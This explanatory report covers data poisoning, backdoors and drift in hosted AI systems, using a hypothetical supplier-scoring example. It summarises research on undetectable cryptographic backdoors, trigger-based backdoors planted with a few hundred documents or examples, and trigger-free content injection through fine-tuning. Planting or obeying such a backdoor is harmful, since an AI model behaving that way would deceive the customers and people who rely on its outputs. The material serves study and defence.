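# Data poisoning and model drift in externally hosted AI systems trained on corporate data

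## How company data reaches an outside model and how its output reaches a decision

Data poisoning means corrupting data that an AI model learns from or receives as input in order to change the model's output. Model drift is a looser term for output that gets worse over time, either because the world has changed since the model was trained or because someone has altered the model. Both problems matter to any company that gives its records to an AI system run by another firm and acts on the output, for instance by ordering from the supplier the system ranks highest.

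An externally hosted AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that training adjusts until the output is useful. The weights stay on the computers of the provider, the firm that trains or runs the model. The customer, the firm that supplies data and uses the output, sends a request over a network and gets an answer back, but cannot inspect the model to find out what produced the answer. Sometimes one company makes the model and a cloud company runs it, so there are two providers.

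Many systems that businesses describe as "trained on our data" look up company documents and pass them to a general model along with the question, without training the model on them. In other cases, the customer has a private, adapted copy of a model. Under their business terms, the large providers may not use customer data to train the general model everybody uses unless the customer agrees. Microsoft calls the belief that it trains shared models on customer data a "very common misconception". The arrangement determines where a bad record can do harm and whether anyone can remove it.

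### Four routes into the system

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specific set of examples. The customer uploads a file of prompts, each paired with the answer it would like to see. The provider then trains the model on the file, which changes the model's weights. Deleting the file afterwards does not undo the training. Microsoft, which hosts models from OpenAI and others on its Azure cloud, stores the file and the resulting model until the customer deletes them, and reserves the model for that customer. OpenAI also promises not to share a customer's custom models with anyone else.

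The staff who compile a fine-tuning file can change its contents, and so can anyone who can change the records it is compiled from, such as a contractor who labels examples or a supplier whose emails end up in the archive. The customer can read every example before the upload and can test the finished model, but it cannot see how each example changed the weights. The provider holds the file but cannot tell whether a delivery marked "late" was late. An attacker may also have a limited view. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind of attacker who can only upload data to a hosted fine-tuning service and observe the output.

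OpenAI is closing this route. It stopped offering self-serve fine-tuning to new users in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing users after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base model, which for GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. A company using one of these models will then have to move its task to a different model, even if the old one worked well.

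A pooled vendor model is one that a vendor trains on many customers' records and offers to all of them, so its weights change for every customer. Such models are usually found in business software. Salesforce's *Einstein and Data Usage in Agentforce Coworker* lists the features that use "global models", the company's term for models that identify trends across many customers' data. Salesforce says that only a few features use them, all predictive, and that it uses anonymised data from every customer that has not opted out. According to the trade site Salesforce Ben, customers had to file a support request to opt out until the Spring 2026 release added a switch. Purchasing software also has pooled models. Coupa's marketing page *Predicting the future of business spend, faster* advertises planning models trained on the purchase orders, inventory records and shipment details of the vendor's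 "vast customer community".

Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking tool Jira, announced a broader form of pooling. Its *Data contribution FAQs* describe a plan to start using customers' data on 17 August 2026 to improve its products for all customers. Text that employees write, such as task descriptions, is included by default on the two cheapest plans, but an administrator on any plan can opt out. Metadata, which includes statistics about that text and common search phrases, is included by default on every plan, and only customers on the most expensive plan can opt out. Some customers, including government bodies, are excluded entirely. The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* reports that the company promised to retrain models if a customer opts out.

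Every contributing firm adds data to a pool like this, mostly without thinking about it, and no firm can inspect what the others add. The vendor can see more, though its privacy measures probably make a strange pattern harder to trace. According to Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI*, the company removes names and email addresses, aggregates the data, and leaves out phrases that are rare across customers. These steps protect confidentiality, but they would not remove a mistake that many customers share.

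Retrieval does not change the general model's weights. When a user asks a question, software searches a document store, picks out passages that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. In Microsoft's version, the documents stay in the storage location the customer has chosen, and the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. Google Cloud's *Data governance and generative AI* describes a search service whose general foundation models stay frozen, but which may automatically build additional models from a customer's data for that customer's own use. So a company that believes it has bought only document search may also have models trained on its data.

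Anyone with editing rights can change a document store, and anyone who can get a document filed there can add to it. At most companies, that includes suppliers and job applicants. If a prompt contains a web address, the system may also fetch that page. The provider's computers process the retrieved passages along with the question. The customer can read its own documents, and many products show which passages the system used. A harmful edit or a correction takes effect as soon as the search index picks it up, and removing a bad document ends its influence on later searches.

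Assistant memory consists of notes that an assistant saves and adds to prompts in later conversations. Again, the model's weights do not change. Stored conversation history is similar but simpler. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that, in one interface, Google keeps prompts, responses and the state of the conversation unless a developer switches storage off. Users add to memory by talking to the assistant, and outsiders can add to it indirectly if the assistant saves a note about a document they wrote. How much of this the customer can inspect depends on the product, and an employee may never look at the saved notes.

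User feedback also turns everyday use into stored data. A click on "good answer" or a typed correction may go to the provider, and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* permit the company to use feedback that customers choose to give about its services. Customers can also collect their own training data. One Microsoft feature, for example, saves pairs of inputs and outputs from live use so that the customer can later fine-tune a model on them. A skewed answer that nobody corrected can then become a training example.

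### What providers may do with business data

By default, the main providers do not train general models on business customers' data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* sets this default for the company's business products and programming interface, and customers must opt in to contribute data. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid the company to train models on customer content unless the customer turns on "Development Partner Mode", as its *Service Specific Terms* call it. Google Cloud and Microsoft require the customer's permission or instruction before such training. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, promises that inputs and outputs on its Bedrock service will never be used to train base models. AWS's *Amazon Model Training & Privacy* also promises that when customers adapt one of Amazon's own models, their data will not be used to train the original.

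These are contractual promises that customers can do little to verify, and they cover only business accounts. Different rules apply when an employee pastes a supplier contract into a personal account. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave users of its Free, Pro and Max plans the choice of whether to let the company train on their conversations. Anthropic may still train on some material from users who decline. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a clause under which Anthropic trains on consumer material when the user gives feedback on it or a safety review flags it.

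A provider that agrees not to train on a customer's data may still store and read it. Google Cloud by default logs prompts, files and responses for up to 30 days when a customer uses OpenAI's flagship models through its platform. Under AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's staff may review the inputs and outputs of some models on Bedrock. Anthropic reserves the right to retain and review data from certain designated models even where it has otherwise promised a customer zero retention. Providers can therefore see much of what passes through their systems, but they are looking for abuse. Microsoft's reviewers, for example, check for violations of its code of conduct, which do not include ranking a supplier badly.

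### The causes of skewed output

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes several kinds of poisoning, three of which work through data. Availability poisoning, or indiscriminate poisoning, degrades the output in general. For example, if a dismissed employee scrambled delivery dates throughout the archive, every supplier's score would become unreliable. Targeted poisoning changes the output for chosen cases, as when someone edits the history of a single supplier so that it alone scores well. Backdoor poisoning plants behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A supplier might get a top score whenever its quotation includes a certain phrase and an ordinary score otherwise, so a buyer who tests the system with ordinary quotations would not notice the backdoor. Li and colleagues list long text templates, themes and cues in another language among the triggers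 that researchers have used.

Faulty data means wrong, outdated or mislabelled records that no attacker introduced. For example, if a clerk enters 04/03 for 4 March and the software reads it as 3 April, an on-time delivery is recorded as a month late.

Two kinds of drift can occur even when every record is accurate. Data drift is a change in the inputs a model receives, compared with those in its training data. For example, a distributor whose old records contain no lead times longer than two weeks might start buying overseas, with lead times of eight weeks. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and the correct answer. Large stocks might once have indicated a badly run supplier but, after a year of shipping delays, indicate a dependable one. Li and colleagues discuss a separate problem, "safety alignment drift", in which a model departs from its original safety policy after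 further training.

A silent update occurs when a provider changes a hosted model's behaviour without a disclosure tied to a named version and date. For example, the same supplier file could score 78 points on Monday and 70 on Tuesday because the provider has replaced the model behind the same name. This differs from an announced retirement, for which OpenAI publishes a shutdown date and normally gives at least six months' notice if the model is generally available. OpenAI also offers pinned versions, with dated identifiers such as "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", which are meant to always return the same model, though whether hosted models stay constant in practice has to be measured.

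### From a delivery record to a purchase order

A hypothetical distributor of plumbing parts buys brass valves from two suppliers, Alder and Birch, and uses a hosted assistant to score suppliers from 0 to 100. The distributor has fine-tuned the model on 3,000 old supplier reviews, each paired with the score an experienced buyer gave at the time, and connected it to a store of delivery records, inspection reports and letters.

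When valves arrive, a warehouse clerk enters the date, the quantity and the number of rejects. Overnight, software copies the entry to the document store. When stocks run low some weeks later, the purchasing system sends the assistant a request to score both suppliers. Retrieval software pulls a dozen passages from the store, and the provider's model processes them with the request and returns two scores with a short justification for each. The purchasing system then drafts an order to the supplier with the higher score. A buyer with forty drafts to clear that morning looks at the scores and approves the order.

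That approval may be the only check on the score, and the contract is likely to make the distributor responsible for it. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, the customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose, including where human review is appropriate. Anthropic does not warrant that outputs are accurate, and in most cases its liability is capped at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

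Suppose a buyer who knew all the facts would score Alder at 83 and Birch at 76. The screen shows Alder at 71 and Birch at 76, so the order goes to Birch. Any of the four causes could have lowered Alder's score by those 12 points.

The cause could be poisoning. Birch's sales agent may have sent in a forged customer letter complaining of cracked Alder valves, which a clerk filed and retrieval now fetches every time. A bribed contractor could have got a similar result by lowering Alder's scores in the fine-tuning file. The data could also be faulty because a software migration swapped days and months in Alder's delivery dates, making half its shipments look late. If the distributor took its scores from a pooled vendor model instead, the swapped dates might be in another company's records.

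Changed conditions would have the same effect. Alder keeps large stocks and charges a little more to cover the cost. The buyers who wrote the old reviews marked suppliers down for that, and the model still reflects their judgement, although shipping delays have since made the stock worth paying for. A new version of the model that gives price more weight would also have this effect, even if nothing had changed at the distributor or in the market.

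In each case the buyer sees a plausible score with a fluent reason beside it: quality complaints, late deliveries, excess stock or high price. These are all ordinary things to read about a supplier, and a real decline at Alder could also lower the score by twelve points. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to check the records and the model behind the score. The forged letter and the swapped dates are false records. A phone call to the letter's supposed author could expose the first, and the paper delivery notes could expose the second. The outdated reviews are all genuine documents, but the model draws the wrong conclusion from them. Someone would detect the new model version only by sending last month's request again and comparing the result with last month's score, which requires having kept both.

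## What theory says about corrupted training data and changing conditions

Some theorems bound how much a given share of corrupted records can change a result, although a company cannot use mathematics to find out whether someone has corrupted its records. Others establish when retraining on newer data helps if the records are genuine but conditions keep changing. All of these theorems depend on assumptions, several of which do not hold for the large language models that companies rent.

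### A small share of bad records

The standard model of corrupted data goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in the 1960s. *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) defines it as drawing each record from the distribution (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the distribution of sound records, Q is an arbitrary, unknown distribution, and ε (epsilon) is the share of records that come from Q. With ε = 0.01, about one record in a hundred is bad, and the bad records aren't labeled. Q can represent an attacker's forgeries or a clerk's typing errors, so the same mathematics covers poisoning and faulty data.

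Suppose a supplier's deliveries arrive 5 days late on average, but 1% of the records wrongly give a delay of 105 days. The average becomes 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 105 = 6 days. The average moves by the share of bad records times the gap between the average bad record and the average sound one. An attacker who can enter any number can therefore move the average as far as he likes with a single record.

The median, the middle value when the records are sorted by size, hardly moves. If the bad 1% are all at the top of the list, the new median is the value that 50.5% of the sound records fall below, instead of 50%. With 10% bad records, that share rises to about 56%. Bad records can move the median to any value only when they make up half of the list.

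Collecting more data does not remove the remaining error. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, notes that if ε stays constant, no method is guaranteed to converge on the true value. Huber's model is also mild in one respect, because the bad records are only added to the sound ones. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) uses a stronger model in which an adversary can look at the sound records before choosing which to replace. This model better describes a bribed contractor who reads the whole file before editing it.

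For a company, the important figure is the share of corrupted records among those behind a particular answer. If an archive holds 20,000 deliveries and only 200 are Alder's, an attacker who controls 1% of the archive could control everything it contains about Alder, and using a median would not help. Robust methods also ignore rare records whether they are false or true. A buyer would want to know if 1% of a supplier's deliveries really do arrive 105 days late, but the median would not show it.

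### Guarantees from separate sub-models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, found a way to guarantee that an individual answer will not change if a limited number of training records are poisoned. A fixed rule computes a number from each training record's contents and uses it to assign the record to one of several groups. A separate sub-model is trained on each group, and the sub-models vote on each answer. An added record falls into only one group, so it can change only one vote.

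Suppose 50 sub-models vote on whether to approve a supplier, with 35 in favour and 15 against. At worst, each poisoned record turns one yes into a no. Nine such records would make the vote 26 to 24, and the supplier would still win approval, but a tenth could produce a tie. The result therefore has a certificate of nine, meaning that no attacker can change it by adding or deleting up to nine records. Editing an existing record can change two votes, because the edited version may fall into a different group, so the certificate covers only four edits.

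The method lowers accuracy because each sub-model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. With 50 sub-models, at least half of the test answers were correct and certified against nine added or deleted images, which is less than 0.02% of the training set. The vote was right 70% of the time, compared with 56% for a single sub-model. With 250 sub-models, the vote's accuracy fell to 56% and the typical certificate to five images. Handwritten digits are much easier to learn from a few examples, and a vote of 3,000 sub-models trained on them reached 93% accuracy with a typical certificate of 509 images.

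The results are better if an attacker can change only the labels, as a contractor who scores genuine supplier files might. All the sub-models can then learn from all the unlabelled examples. On CIFAR-10, this version tolerated 392 changed labels for at least half of the test images and kept 89% accuracy.

Training takes relatively little computing because each sub-model sees little data. The 50 CIFAR-10 sub-models took about a minute and a half each on one graphics processor. But every later question has to go to all 50, which would take a lot of computing with a large hosted model. There may be no way to get such guarantees with much less computing. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture, which is still unproven, is true and the sub-models learn as efficiently as any method can, partition defences come within a constant factor of the best possible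 protection.

The plumbing distributor from the earlier example would have to split its 3,000 reviews into 50 files of 60 and pay for 50 fine-tuned models. The guarantee would cover only those reviews. All 50 models would start from the same general model, so a backdoor in it could appear in all of them. A certificate also gives only a lower limit on how many poisoned examples an attacker needs, and experiments are needed to show how many are enough in practice.

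### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Partition voting assumes that whoever trains the sub-models is honest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked what a dishonest trainer could do. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could sell this service to applicants. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past loans, but this won't reveal the backdoor because ordinary applications never set it off.

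In the "black-box" version, the bank can send inputs to the model and see the outputs but cannot look inside, as is usual for a company that uses an externally hosted model. The construction relies on digital signatures, which are strings of characters that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but anyone can check with a public key. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the ordinary model. It treats part of each application as a message and the rest as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer.

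The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. If it holds, the trainer can add such a backdoor to any model, and no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and altered models differ. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Catching a few doctored applications would not help either, because old signatures do not reveal how to make new ones. However, someone who could read the model's code might notice the signature check, because this construction does not disguise it.

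In the "white-box" version, the inspector sees everything, including the weights and the training data. Here Goldwasser and colleagues proved their result for particular networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator and stay fixed during training. The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them. Detecting the pattern would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard enough to base encryption on. A variant for another kind of network with one hidden layer relies on the difficulty of finding a faint signal in noisy data, a problem known as sparse PCA. This type of backdoor is easier to copy because the trigger is the same small addition to every input, so anyone who sees one application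 before and after the change can work out the key.

These theorems show that an undetectable backdoor is possible, but not that any provider has planted one or that ordinary training creates them. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves call the white-box result a "proof-of-concept". *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives one reason the white-box proof does not carry over directly to modern language models: training adjusts many layers that depend on one another. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to deep networks, but only if the first layer consists of fixed random numbers and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. These limits are less reassuring for a customer who can only send questions, because the black-box result does not have them.

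A supplier who slips false records into a training file is much less powerful than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker cannot hide a backdoor in this cryptographic sense if they can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on a set of labelled examples can teach a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many such examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this, as both the attack and the defender's reconstruction did no better than chance when the trigger depended on a secret that was hard to learn. But the proof assumes that the defender has the model's weights and a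 supply of labelled triggers, and the customer of a hosted model usually has neither.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two years after the first paper, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that an undetectable backdoor can sometimes be removed. The paper compares its method to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

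The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but is wrong for about 15% of inputs. A user who wants 17 + 25 and suspects the program will get it wrong can pick a random number, say 60, and ask for 17 + 60 and 25 − 60 instead. The program should return 77 and 65, which add up to 142, or 42 after dropping the first digit. The random number cancels out, so the user gets the answer without asking the program for 17 + 25. Most rounds give the right answer, so the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result.

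To do something similar with a model, the defender needs to know how the correct answers at different inputs are related. For example, if the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input, the defender can check a given input by querying the model at random points on a line through it and extrapolating from the answers. Corrupting the model only near that input then doesn't help an attacker. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved versions of this for relations close to linear functions, polynomials and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

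The method needs no access to the weights, so in principle a customer could use it on a hosted model. It requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the customer can test. It also magnifies errors. In the basic linear version, the guaranteed margin of error is multiplied by 20 times the number of input variables, or by 200 for a model with ten. The largest obstacle is that the method assumes the correct answers follow a pattern. If they don't, queries about other inputs reveal nothing about the input that matters, and the paper proves that no such method can then beat training a new model. Nobody has described such a pattern for judging a supplier's letters and inspection reports, so the result offers little help with the distributor's assistant.

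### Changed inputs and changed answers

In Huber's model, the distribution P of sound records stays the same and false records mix with it. With drift, every record may be sound, but P changes. For an input x and its correct answer y, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x), where P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs and P(y|x) describes how likely each answer is for a given input.

Data drift, such as the distributor's longer lead times from overseas, is a change in P(x). It does no harm if the model has learned the right answer for every possible input, but it does harm when the new inputs are of a kind the model rarely saw in training. Concept drift, such as the new meaning of large stocks, is a change in P(y|x). The inputs can look the same as before while the model's answers become wrong. A company can therefore detect data drift from the inputs alone, for instance with a statistical test,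 but needs to know the correct answers to detect concept drift. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use "concept drift" more broadly, for any change over time in the distribution a model has to learn.

A change in how common a problem is can make a model much less useful even if the model works exactly as well as before. Suppose that an alarm catches 90% of deliveries that will be late (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 95% of those that will be on time (its specificity). The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the base rate, the share of all deliveries that are late:

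correct alarms = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

For 1,000 deliveries, this gives:

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 18 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 27% |
| Share of all deliveries judged correctly | 94.5% | 94.9% |

A buyer who learned to trust the alarm when it was right two times out of three will now usually be chasing suppliers who were going to deliver on time. P(late | alarm) has fallen, although the alarm itself has not changed. Overall accuracy, the figure a vendor is most likely to report, has risen slightly.

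### When decisions change the next training data

Conditions can also change because of the model itself. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. If the help works, the prediction turns out wrong, and a model retrained on the results may classify such students as never having been at risk.

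The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on recent data. But if each new model changes the data again, retraining may never end. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining it on the data it has itself produced returns the same model. One of their examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to lending. Suppose 70% of a group of customers pay late, and the lender raises their charges according to the rate its model predicts. For every 4 percentage points by which the prediction exceeds 50%, the higher charges add 1 point to the original 70%. The first model predicts 70%, which pushes the true rate to 75%. The next model predicts 75%, and the true rate rises to 76.25%. After a few more rounds, the predicted and true rates settle at about 76.7%.

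The stable model accurately predicts a situation that it has made worse, and another model could have a smaller error. In this example, a model that predicted 90% would push the true rate to 80%. It would exaggerate the risk, but its average squared error would be lower (0.170 instead of 0.179) because it would make the customers' behaviour easier to predict. A lender that looked only at the error would therefore prefer it.

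Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if s < γ/β. The sensitivity, s, is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ (gamma) measures how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β (beta) measures how strongly a change in the data or the model can alter the slope of that error. If two models differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most s × d, and the models retrained on those data differ by at most s × (β/γ) × d. When the factor s × β/γ is below 1, the difference shrinks with every round. In the lending example this factor is 0.25, so each round removes three-quarters of the remaining distance to the stable model.

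If any of the conditions fails, retraining can alternate between models forever. Retraining can also settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which, for s between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges on the model with the highest error once the model's effect on the data is included. The theorem suits fairly simple scoring models, such as the regression formulas many lenders use, but not large neural networks, whose training error lacks the required bowl-like shape.

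A strict cut-off breaks the condition even for simple models. If a bank lends only to people who score at least 600, a tiny change to the model can move an applicant from 599 to 600, and so from refusal to approval. No finite s covers such a jump. Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that, even with such a cut-off, a lender can always reach a form of stability by choosing at random among several models, if the training error is convex, which rules out false low points. The number of models the lender has to try grows roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable values in each. That might be practical for a scorecard with twenty values, but not for a language model with billions.

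Lenders have a further problem, because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 80%. People who have recently changed jobs repay 90% of the time, but a batch of faulty records leads the model to predict 70%. The bank rejects them all, so it never collects the repayment records that would correct the mistake. Retraining immediately settles on the wrong prediction, and the model still looks accurate across all the loans the bank has made.

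The condition s < γ/β gives no protection here because it assumes that the bank sees everyone's outcome, but the bank sees only the outcomes of applicants it approved. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining on accepted applicants alone can end arbitrarily far from the stable model, even if the predictions don't affect anyone's behaviour (s = 0). In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi (2024) used data from a randomised trial that represented the whole population of borrowers to test a method that infers how some rejected applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi found "modest potential" for improving the scores this way, and better prospects in correcting how lenders evaluate their models.

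*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. The distributor faces the same trade-off when it orders valves. Once a forged letter or a swapped date has pushed Alder's score below Birch's, every order goes to Birch, and Alder has no new deliveries to improve its record. The distributor can find out how Alder would perform now only by occasionally ordering from it despite its score.

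## Experiments on models trained with poisoned or faulty data

Levine and Feizi's certificates give the number of poisoned examples that a system is guaranteed to withstand. Other researchers have corrupted a known number of training examples and measured how the finished model's output changes. The amount of corrupted data needed to cause harm depends on the kind of corruption. An attacker who wants to change the output only in rare cases may need a few dozen or a few hundred examples, however large the training set is. Scattered mistakes have usually done little measurable harm until they made up more than a tenth of the data.

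### A backdoor from 250 documents

A language model's first and longest training stage, called pretraining, uses text collected mainly from the public web, where anyone can publish. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on this share.

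Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). For each size, they used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set, and ran every combination three times.

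Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to train a model that writes normally until the phrase appears in a prompt and then produces gibberish. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 corresponds to visibly damaged text.

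The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were not protected by being trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The result seems to conflict with Huber's model, in which the damage depends on the share of bad records. A likely explanation is that the trigger phrase almost never appears in clean text, so nearly all documents containing it are poisoned, no matter how much clean text is added. Souly and colleagues add that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset any dilution.

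An attacker could probably place 250 documents on the web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of a typical pretraining set. That share is more than a thousand times what was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter models.

It is less clear whether such a backdoor would survive until customers use the model. In a second series of experiments, the researchers took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed. Training the model to answer German questions in English then reduced the backdoor's success almost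 to zero.

That last step imitated the alignment training that providers give their models before release, but the researchers knew which behaviour they were removing. A provider that doesn't know what a backdoor does cannot choose its training examples as well. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive a realistic version of this training, and they describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive.

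Gibberish is also easy to teach and easy to notice. A buyer who got a page of random characters instead of a supplier score would report it to the IT department. A subtler behaviour, such as lowering one supplier's score by 12 points when a certain phrase appears, might take more examples to teach. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more examples.

### Backdoors in a fine-tuning file

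Providers handle pretraining, but customers compile their own fine-tuning files, which are far smaller than pretraining datasets. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that normally refuses harmful requests, on files in which some examples showed it complying after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed to teach the model this behavior hardly changed as they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned model still refused harmful requests.

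The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's commercial fine-tuning service, where they had the same access as any other customer. They also used the service to teach the model to answer in German after a trigger, with training files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 questions and answers. For all three file sizes, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to raise the attack success rate, the share of targeted test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted, above 80%.

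In the distributor's file of 3,000 supplier reviews, 50 to 90 examples would be about 2% to 3%. A contractor who labels a few hundred reviews could reach that number, but a supplier whose letters only occasionally end up in the file probably could not.

The learning rate and the order of the training examples also influence how well poisoning works. The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. When Souly and colleagues lowered it from the highest to the lowest value they tried, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success in a file of 1,000 rose from 20 to 90. When the poisoned examples came at the beginning of Llama's training, the clean examples that followed mostly erased their effect, and the backdoor was almost gone after 100,000 clean examples.

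On the commercial service, further training on 100 German questions with English answers was also enough to cut the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. This required knowing that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German, but not knowing the trigger.

### Poisoning without a trigger

A backdoor is useful only if the attacker can get the trigger into a live request. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, studied attacks without this limitation, in which the poisoned model inserts the attacker's content whenever a user asks for a type of task the attacker has chosen. This is closer to what a dishonest supplier might want, since every request for a supplier comparison would set off the attack.

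Sun and colleagues combined 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks with 10 poisoned examples of another task, writing a poem from a title. The poisoned poems all mentioned something the attacker had chosen. In some versions of the data it was a fixed item, such as the year 1997 or Guatemala, and in others it was any member of a category, such as any Central American country. The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on these datasets and counted how many of the models' new poems contained the chosen content.

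With the version that worked best on each model, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70%. The highest figure was 91.5%, and the lowest was 57.1%, for Mistral-7B. But the average over all models and all 16 versions was 38.8%. An attacker who can test the versions on a similar model first might get close to the higher figures, while one who has to guess which version will work should expect a result nearer the average.

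Success rates differed widely between versions. When each poisoned poem mentioned a fixed item five times, the average success rate was 57.7%, compared with 26.0% for a single mention. The models could also learn a general rule from ten examples. In one version, the poisoned poems contained seven different years, but the finished models used 39 on average, most of them not in the poisoned data. The models did not generalise this way from a few people's names, and the success rate for names as a category was only 12.7%.

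The attack had little visible effect outside the targeted task. On other tasks, the chosen content appeared in 0.47% of answers on average, although two models averaged more than 1% and the worst single case reached 6.6%. Scores on three standard benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning differed from the original models' scores by an average of 1 percentage point, and were sometimes higher. A company that relied on such benchmarks would miss the attack, but someone who read a few dozen of the poems might well notice the repeated mentions of Guatemala.

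Sun and colleagues chose creative writing, such as poems, because an unexpected place or name can blend in there. They did not test structured tasks such as multiple-choice questions, but their results suggest that many business tasks would be harder targets. The attack's average success rate fell to 22.0% when the models expanded a summary into a story, and to 12.3% when they wrote a story around given facts. The attacker's content had less room when the input determined more of the output. In purchasing, a supplier score depends on a long file of deliveries and inspections, which leaves a properly working model little freedom.

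With a single mention of a fixed item, the success rate also fell as outputs got longer, from 33.7% at about 100 words to 11.4% at 1,000 words. A follow-up experiment indicated that this happened because the longer examples diluted the signal, not because long texts were harder to write. The risk may therefore be higher for a company whose assistant returns a number and two sentences of justification, although even the shortest outputs in the experiment were poems rather than answers of this kind.

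The design also favoured the attacker because the clean part of the file contained no poems, so every example of the targeted task was poisoned, just as every document with Souly and colleagues' trigger was. The distributor's file consists entirely of supplier reviews, so the model would be trained on 2,990 genuine examples of the task alongside ten forged ones. The forged reviews might have more influence if they all concerned one supplier that the other reviews seldom mention.

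Some changes to the training procedure made the attack much weaker. Sun and colleagues normally trained the models to reproduce only the answers in the file. When they trained three of the models to predict the instructions as well, the attack's average success rate fell from 38.6% to 17.7%. The drop ranged from 7 percentage points for one model to 33 for another.

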